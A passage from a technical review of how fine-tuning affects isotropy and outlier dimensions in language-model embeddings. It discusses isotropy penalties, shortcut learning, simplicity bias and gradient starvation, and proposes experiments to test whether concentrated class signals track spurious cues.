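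I-STAR computes its penalty from a single isotropy score for the token vectors of all layers together, not just the sentence embedding. With λ = 1, isotropy rose mainly in the early layers, and the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff see this as further evidence that outlier dimensions in the last layers are crucial to the model's decisions. But changes in the early layers alone can raise the combined score, so isotropy may have risen there only because it was easiest to raise.

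### Rescaling what the head reads

Zhou, Lin and Ren (2020) made the variance less concentrated and also report gains. Their method, IsoBN, multiplies each coordinate j of the sentence embedding by approximately 1/(σⱼγⱼ)^β just before the classification head. Here σⱼ is the coordinate's standard deviation, γⱼ is the sum of its squared correlations with all coordinates, including itself, and β sets the strength of the scaling. This shrinks coordinates that vary a lot or correlate strongly with others, and a final rescaling keeps the total variance the same.

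With IsoBN, the average score over seven GLUE tasks rose from 81.37 to 82.36 for BERT-base and from 88.16 to 88.98 for RoBERTa-large. Most of the improvement came from the four small datasets, where BERT gained an average of 1.6 points and RoBERTa 1.3, compared with 0.15 and 0.25 on the three large ones. BERT's gain on RTE, from 67.87% to 70.75%, is about eight validation examples. Zhou and colleagues report medians of five seeds on the validation data they also used to choose the settings, and IsoBN had an extra setting, β, to tune.

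These gains don't contradict the I-STAR results, because IsoBN takes no information away from the head. A linear head can undo the rescaling by dividing each weight by the matching factor. But IsoBN does change how strongly training acts on each coordinate, because the factor also multiplies the gradient, as LayerNorm's gains do. High-variance coordinates therefore get smaller gradients than before. This could help most when a small dataset allows few updates, which fits the pattern of gains, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

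Zhou and colleagues also found that the head hardly changes during fine-tuning. Within the ten directions with the largest variance, the cosine similarity between the head's initial and final weights was close to 1 (0.9997 for RoBERTa on CoLA). The direction with the largest variance alone accounted for over 90% of the variance in the class scores. They conclude that dominant directions keep the classifier from using other information, but a dominant direction may itself encode the class by the end of training. The nearly fixed head also supports the conjecture that fine-tuning aligns a coordinate's existing variation with the class instead of changing the head's weight on that coordinate.

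It is unclear whether the models trained with IsoBN ended up more isotropic. On MRPC, IsoBN reduced the top direction's share of variance in BERT from 76% to 37%, but that measurement used pretrained embeddings. IsoBN rescales individual coordinates, so it is closer to an experiment on outlier dimensions than I-STAR is, but the study didn't test how well single coordinates can classify examples.

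### Removing directions after training

In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) changed isotropy only after training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on STS-B to make the cosine similarity of two averaged sentence vectors match human ratings. They then centred the vectors and removed either the 12 directions with the most variance or the 700 with the least. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

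| Model | Unchanged | Top 12 removed | Bottom 700 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.14 | 69.20 | not reported |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.41 | 82.14 | 82.93 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 33.99 | 65.99 | not reported |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.08 | 79.71 | 78.59 |

Removing the top directions greatly improves the pretrained models but harms the fine-tuned ones. This is consistent with the idea that those directions carry variation unrelated to the task before fine-tuning and variation useful for it afterward. Rajaee and Pilehvar go too far in concluding that the fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions. BERT still scores 82.14 with the other 756 directions, and RoBERTa loses more from removing the bottom 700 than from removing the top 12. The models also couldn't adapt to the removal, so the result can't show how well they would learn the task under an isotropy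 penalty.

Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning raises or lowers isotropy. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that it rose on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, although the embeddings remained far from isotropic. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) found that it fell on every target dataset after BERT was trained to classify users' requests. *Shrink the longest* (2025) reports a fall too, and attributes part of it to a new direction perpendicular to the plane that separates the classes. The tasks may explain the difference, since a classifier, unlike a similarity model, needs a direction that separates the classes.

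The measure may also contribute. Rajaee and Pilehvar and the intent-detection study sum exp(u·h) over all hidden states h for each direction u in a set, then divide the smallest sum by the largest. This ratio depends on the scale of the vectors. If the values are ±1 along one direction and ±0.5 along another, the ratio is 0.73. Doubling every value lowers it to 0.41, although the relative variances are unchanged.

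Average cosine similarity has a different flaw, because it depends on the mean of the hidden states. CosReg, a penalty on high cosine similarity, moves that mean towards zero but doesn't even out the variance. After Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with CosReg, its last layer had an IsoScore* of only 0.004. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) likewise found that CosReg left isotropy almost unchanged on GLUE tasks. By one of that paper's measures, however, BERT already scored 0.91 out of 1 on SST-2 without a penalty. Claims that isotropy helps or hurts are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify the measure and the layer.

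### Do accurate classifiers need concentrated variance?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy conflicts with classification in principle. Tight clusters require small distances between texts of the same class and large distances between classes. In their simplified version, isotropy requires all distances to be large. They also argue that the best solution for a linear classifier shrinks each class to a point, so it must be anisotropic. With two classes, this solution is complete neural collapse, and its IsoScore* is 0.

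Isotropy rules out tight class clusters, but a linear classifier can be accurate without them. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 1 in each of 768 perpendicular directions and no correlations between them, so IsoScore* is 1. Along one direction, two equally common classes have averages 0.95 on either side of the centre and a standard deviation of 0.31 within each class, which gives a total variance of 0.95² + 0.31², or about 1. If each class is normally distributed along that direction, a threshold at the centre labels 99.9% of texts correctly. The classes still aren't tight clusters, because texts of the same class differ along the other 767 directions.

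Mickus and colleagues tested their argument by training embeddings directly, without a language model. As training continued, IsoScore fell and the silhouette score, which measures how well the classes form clusters, rose. On eight GLUE tasks with embeddings from three models, the correlation between the two scores was always below −0.83. These correlations add little evidence, because two quantities that change steadily during the same training run will correlate strongly regardless of how they are related. Mickus and colleagues used no held-out data, and they acknowledge that enforcing isotropy could still be a reasonable way to reduce overfitting.

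They also suggest that isotropy helps mainly in tasks that need graded rankings, such as sentence similarity and retrieval, where clusters cause abrupt jumps in similarity. *REZE* (2026) fits this idea, since its training method for text-embedding models produced higher IsoScores and more robust results than standard training. Other evidence fits less well. BERT and DistilBERT improved on STS-B, a similarity task, when I-STAR lowered isotropy, and IsoBN's gains include classification tasks. The penalty in *Shrink the longest* reduced anisotropy in RoBERTa on MRPC, and performance stayed mostly on par with ordinary fine-tuning.

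### Larger models

No one appears to have published a test of I-STAR or IsoBN on a classifier fine-tuned from a model with billions of parameters. The closest test used continued pretraining. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) trained nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on text in ten African languages, applying I-STAR to the last layer only, with λ = 1. IsoScore rose in all nine models, by 0.027 in Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to about 110 more effective directions. Average scores on language-understanding and mathematics tasks stayed within 0.2 points of those from training without the penalty. Meyer and Buys also tried negative values of λ while choosing their settings and found no benefit.

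In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) selected individual coordinates with unusually large average activations, about 5% of the total in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing them raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it to 35. The researchers then froze the weights of several models and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one multiplier per coordinate in each layer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 70.0% to 79.5%, while training all its weights raised it to 77.2%. Training only the multipliers for coordinates outside the selected group gave nearly the same accuracy as training every multiplier. The models could therefore improve without directly rescaling their outliers, although generating solutions to mathematics problems is a very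 different task from assigning one of two labels.

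## Is the concentrated signal a shortcut?

Nearly all the scores so far come from texts much like the training texts. A coordinate can predict the label well on such texts without tracking the property the label stands for. It may track an accidental regularity instead, such as positive reviews usually being longer in one collection, and then fail on texts without it.

Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on new data of the same kind as the training data. It fails only when the data change systematically, while the intended rule still works. The intended rule depends on what people want from the classifier, so measuring the embeddings alone can't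 show that a rule is a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily labelled new pictures that followed this pattern, but it fell to random guessing once location no longer matched the label, because it had learned where the shapes were. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training data, because the moons were smaller.

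Calling an outlier dimension a shortcut could mean that it follows an accidental cue, that fine-tuning kept only what separates the training classes and lost other useful information, or just that the geometry is simple, because one number and one cut-off decide the label. Simplicity alone is not a fault, since a linear head reduces every two-class decision to one number, even when the classifier is perfect. A last-layer coordinate is also computed from the whole text, and that computation can be as complicated as the task requires. This makes it different from the single pixel that some image classifiers depend on, an example Geirhos and colleagues mention, because a pixel is raw input and contains almost nothing about the rest of the picture.

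### Two coordinates with the same score

Ordinary test scores can't show whether a coordinate follows a cue, as a made-up example illustrates. Half of the reviews in a collection are positive. In 92% of all reviews the wording matches the verdict, meaning that positive reviews contain more praising than critical words and negative reviews contain more critical than praising words. In one model, a coordinate follows the verdict but gets 8% of reviews wrong, regardless of their wording. In another model, a coordinate follows only the balance of praising and critical words, without error. Both coordinates take the values +10 and −10, and both match the verdict in 92% of reviews.

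| | Follows the verdict | Follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 100 |
| Difference between class averages | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews | 92% | 92% |
| Accuracy when wording matches the verdict in half the reviews | 92% | 50% |
| Accuracy when wording always opposes the verdict | 92% | 0% |

Rudman and colleagues measured variance and ordinary accuracy, which are the same for both coordinates.

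Someone who knows to look for the cue can still find it using ordinary reviews. Among the 8% of reviews with misleading wording, one coordinate predicts the label correctly 92% of the time and the other never does. In SST-2's validation set, 8% would be about 70 reviews, enough to see the difference. This check doesn't work for the stars and moons, because location matched the label in every ordinary picture.

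A coordinate that follows only a cue can't predict the label better than the cue does, so a high score also rules out weak cues. GPT-2's principal outlier dimension labels almost 92% of SST-2 reviews correctly, so any cue it follows must be about that reliable. The word-sequence classifier in Radford and colleagues' comparison was far less accurate on similar sentences, so a crude count of positive words is an unlikely explanation. On MRPC, the coordinate is only modestly more accurate than always giving the more common answer, so a rather weak cue, such as the number of words the two sentences share, might be enough to explain its score.

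### Simplicity bias

Training may favour a cue because it is simpler than the intended feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests this with features that predict the label equally well but differ in complexity. It measures complexity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs, so a feature is simple if one cut-off separates the classes and more complex if the classes lie in alternating bands.

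They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, relies almost entirely on a simple feature when its input also contains a banded one. The simple feature is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, while the banded feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. The remaining inputs are noise.

When training starts from small random weights, the first update to a feature's weights is roughly proportional to the average of the feature's value times the label (−1 or +1). This average is 1 for the simple feature, but 0 for the banded feature if the two outer bands are equally common, because they cancel out. The simple feature therefore gains weight immediately, and the network can get the training examples right before it learns anything from the bands.

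Shah and colleagues also trained four standard image networks on pictures made of two halves. One class combined a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a one with a photograph of a truck. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced each half in turn with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the digits left the networks unable to separate the classes, while replacing the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four networks scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

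The preference can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks used the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

These results apply only partly to outlier dimensions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. Shah and colleagues also define simplicity in terms of the input, whereas a cut-off on a last-layer coordinate is simple in the embedding but may correspond to a very complicated boundary between texts. Shah and colleagues rotated their artificial inputs at random, so their networks were finding a simple direction, not a raw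 coordinate. Simplicity bias might explain why a model prefers a cue, but not why the class signal should be concentrated in one coordinate.

### Gradient starvation

The cross-entropy loss can also slow the learning of a second feature once the first one works. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) analyses this effect. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how features that are common within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

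The effect follows from the size of the gradient, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. When two classes are equally likely, this factor is 0.5. If a cue alone raises the correct class's score 4 above the other's, p is 0.982 and the factor falls to 0.018. The gradient from that example is then 28 times smaller for other features, even if they would be more reliable on new data.

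Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, using a linear approximation of a network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When their definitions are applied to a linear head on frozen embeddings, the features are the main directions in which the embeddings vary around zero, and a feature's strength depends on its mean squared value. A high-variance direction can therefore starve others. If a pretrained outlier dimension happened to vary with a cue, it would have an advantage from the start. But the theorem describes the end of training with fixed features, whereas GPT-2's fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data and changed the features.

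The paper illustrates the effect with points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, the network used both axes. When the classes were shifted slightly, leaving a gap of 0.1 between them, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimiser didn't help. Penalising the squared class scores instead of the weights did help, because it stops the leading feature from growing so far.

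Researchers could use the same penalty to test whether starvation concentrates the class signal in GPT-2. They would fine-tune the model with and without the penalty, then compare how much of the signal is in the principal outlier dimension and how well each version performs on texts where a known cue fails. Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature also works on new data.

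### When a cue improves the prediction

A model may also use a cue simply because it adds information. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, works this out for a label equal to s + ρn plus random noise, where s is the intended signal and n is an independent cue with variance 1. Ignoring n raises the mean squared error by ρ² above the minimum, or by 0.09 when ρ = 0.3. The best predictor therefore responds to n, even if someone later uses that predictor on data where n no longer matters.

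This result requires the cue to help after the model has taken the intended signal into account, but it doesn't require a preference for simple features. Rajput doesn't think SST-2 meets the requirement, and he treats his experiments on it as separate from the theorem.

### A biased head on a useful embedding

A classifier that relies on a cue may still have the better feature in its embedding. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this in 2023 with last-layer retraining, which Hill and colleagues later examined in BERT. Kirichenko's team trained a classifier normally, froze all but the final layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of examples where the cue no longer predicted the label. On common tests of accidental cues, this often matched methods designed to make the whole network robust.

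For example, suppose one coordinate follows the wording of a review with values of ±10 and another follows the verdict with values of ±2. If the head gives both a weight of 1, the wording always determines the prediction. Retraining the head on reviews where wording and verdict are unrelated moves the first weight towards zero, so the verdict determines the prediction instead, even though the embedding hasn't changed.

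This is also a good reply to the argument from gradient starvation. Pretraining may already have built the useful features. If so, small gradients during fine-tuning would not develop them further, but would not erase them either.

A threshold rule on a single outlier dimension can't be repaired in this way, because it uses only that coordinate. Researchers could use this difference to test what the dimension encodes. If a retrained head did well on the balanced reviews but a new cut-off on the outlier dimension didn't, the dimension would be tracking the cue while other coordinates encoded the label. If both did well, the outlier dimension would encode the label too.

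### Texts that separate the cue from the label

Shah and colleagues could swap half of a picture, but nobody can remove the words that two sentences share and leave the sentences intact. Researchers instead write texts where a likely cue and the correct label disagree. Three such collections correspond to tasks in GLUE:

- HANS tests inference with sentence pairs that share most of their words. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".
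- PAWS tests paraphrase in a similar way. "Trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds" have the same words but different meanings.
- Contrast sets change an existing test example slightly so that the correct answer changes. A sentiment example might replace "not a dull moment" with "not a bright moment".

These collections appeared in 2019 and 2020, and BERT-type classifiers trained on ordinary data did considerably worse on them than on their usual test sets. On PAWS, adding examples of the same kind to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models could learn the distinction. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar failure on a task that required choosing the right line of argument. BERT had learned to use the word "not" as a cue to the correct answer, and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues.

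The problem persists in larger models. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues in text classification data, including writing style and mentions of particular concepts. It tested BERT, three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and methods designed to resist cues, and describes resistance to the subtler cues as an unresolved challenge. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning generative models on mathematics, instruction-following and document questions, with the strength of the spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no training method was best in every case.

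There seems to be no well-known test of an outlier dimension on HANS, PAWS or contrast sets, although one may exist. A whole classifier's failures on these datasets don't show whether the outlier dimension tracks a shortcut cue, because the classifier can fail through its other dimensions.

The experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would fit the cut-off on ordinary training data, then score both the coordinate and the whole model on texts where the cue carries no information about the label. The most likely reading of each result would be:

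| Outlier dimension | Whole model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | Stays accurate | Neither depends much on this cue |
| Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Both follow the cue |
| Falls to chance | Stays accurate | The dimension follows the cue, and other coordinates correct it |
| Stays accurate | Falls to chance | The model uses the cue through other coordinates |

The new texts might also shift every value on the coordinate, so that the old cut-off no longer lies between the classes. Choosing a new cut-off on part of the new data would show whether the coordinate still separates them. The researchers would have to keep the same label on each side of the cut-off, because if the cue always opposed the label, swapping the labels would give a perfect score to a coordinate that follows only the cue.

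Testing GPT-2 on PAWS after training it on QQP would be a good first experiment, because its principal outlier dimension does well on ordinary question pairs. Testing it on HANS after training it on RTE would be less useful, because a low score could just mean that GPT-2 never properly learned RTE.

A related method could help to find the cue. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) finds words that strongly affect a sentiment classifier and sorts them into genuine and accidental ones. It compares the words across datasets and replaces them with words of similar meaning, on the theory that replacing an accidental word is more likely to change the prediction. Applied to an outlier dimension, the method would compare how much the dimension's value changes when a critic praises a different director with how much it changes when "superb"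 becomes "dreadful".

### What fine-tuning can lose

A coordinate could track the label accurately while the rest of the embedding lost information. A sentiment classifier would then work on every kind of film review but also confidently classify a cake recipe as positive or negative, because nothing in the recipe's embedding would mark it as unusual.

Kumar and colleagues (2022) call one form of this loss feature distortion. Full fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on shifted data even when it does better on ordinary data, according to the summary of their result in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026). This can happen in a linear model where the features of an input x are Bx and the head computes the score v·Bx. The gradient for the matrix B is (p − y)vxᵀ, where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of class 1. An input perpendicular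 to every training input therefore keeps its old features, while the head adapts to the new features of the training inputs. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because it doesn't change B.

Yang and colleagues studied a stronger form of lost information in image classifiers. Each of their eight datasets covered one narrow domain, such as satellite pictures or tissue samples. Features shared by the whole domain don't help to tell its classes apart, so the loss does little to preserve them. On six datasets, a network with 2,048 coordinates had about as many effective directions of variation as there were classes. It kept far more directions on the other two, rocks and waste, where pictures of the same class look very different. A network can have few effective directions even when its classes haven't shrunk to points. For yoga poses, one of the six datasets, 65% of the variance still lay within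 the classes.

They then used DINOv2, a model pretrained on varied images without labels, to detect unfamiliar pictures by their distance from the known classes. They set the detector to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures and counted how many familiar ones it wrongly flagged.

| Unfamiliar pictures | False alarms, frozen DINOv2 | False alarms, fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| From another domain | 1.09% | 22.30% |
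| New classes from the same domain | 81.21% | 68.30% |

Fine-tuning made the model much worse at detecting a change of domain but somewhat better at detecting new classes, so the embedding lost some information and gained some. Yang and colleagues say that the effective number of directions falls as DINOv2 is fine-tuned, but their detailed measurements are for a different network. The training ran for 75 passes over the data, compared with three for GPT-2. No one appears to have measured the same effect in a classifier with an outlier dimension.

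Rajput's experiments are closer to the GLUE classifiers because they measure how fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 changes its response to rewording. He replaced words with synonyms, measured how far the first token's hidden state moved, and compared this distance with the movement caused by edits that were not paraphrases.

| Version of BERT | Movement under synonyms | Relative to other edits |
|---|---|---|
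| Pretrained | 0.0244 | 0.765 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.0375 | 0.681 |
| Fine-tuned with a stability penalty | 0.0033 | 0.633 |

Relative to other edits, the fine-tuned BERT responds less to synonyms than the pretrained one does. Its response to synonyms grew by 54%, as the first column shows, but dividing the first column by the second implies that its response to other edits grew by about 73%. We would expect this from a feature that follows sentiment, although the other edits didn't necessarily change the sentiment.

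The measurements need to be replicated before we can rely on them much. Rajput also reports the movement under synonyms as 4.38 for the fine-tuned model and 1.01 with the penalty, which is about a fourfold reduction. The figures in the table imply an elevenfold reduction, and a change of units can't explain the difference. The results are for the whole hidden state, and an outlier dimension could behave differently.

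### Real feature or by-product?

The best evidence that the signal is a real feature is that much of the class information existed before fine-tuning, at least for sentiment. But pretrained models also represent cues that could serve as shortcuts. Predicting words requires information about negation, style and repeated words, and a linear probe would find those cues just as readily. The presence of class information before fine-tuning therefore shows that fine-tuning didn't build the signal from nothing, but it doesn't show whether the signal is a real feature or a shortcut.

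The persistence of outlier dimensions is weaker evidence, because a dimension can remain an outlier while fine-tuning changes what it responds to. On the real-feature view, the dimension could be like an output channel shared across tasks, and the computation feeding it can be faithful to each task.

The training objective can make classes separate along few directions, whatever information distinguishes them. Large networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, and the loss then pushes the training classes apart in the same way. A concentrated signal on training data is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment. But memorised labels don't help on new reviews, and GPT-2's coordinate classifies new reviews well. The objective can explain why the signal is concentrated without explaining what information it contains, so the signal can be a by-product of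 the objective and still be a real feature.

An experiment with shuffled labels would separate these effects. Researchers could give random labels to a few thousand reviews, fine-tune GPT-2 until it had memorised them, and find the most accurate coordinate on the training set. If it was again the principal outlier dimension, the objective and the pretrained variance would be enough to explain where the signal is concentrated. Researchers would still need texts that separate the cue from the label to find out what the signal follows when the labels are real.
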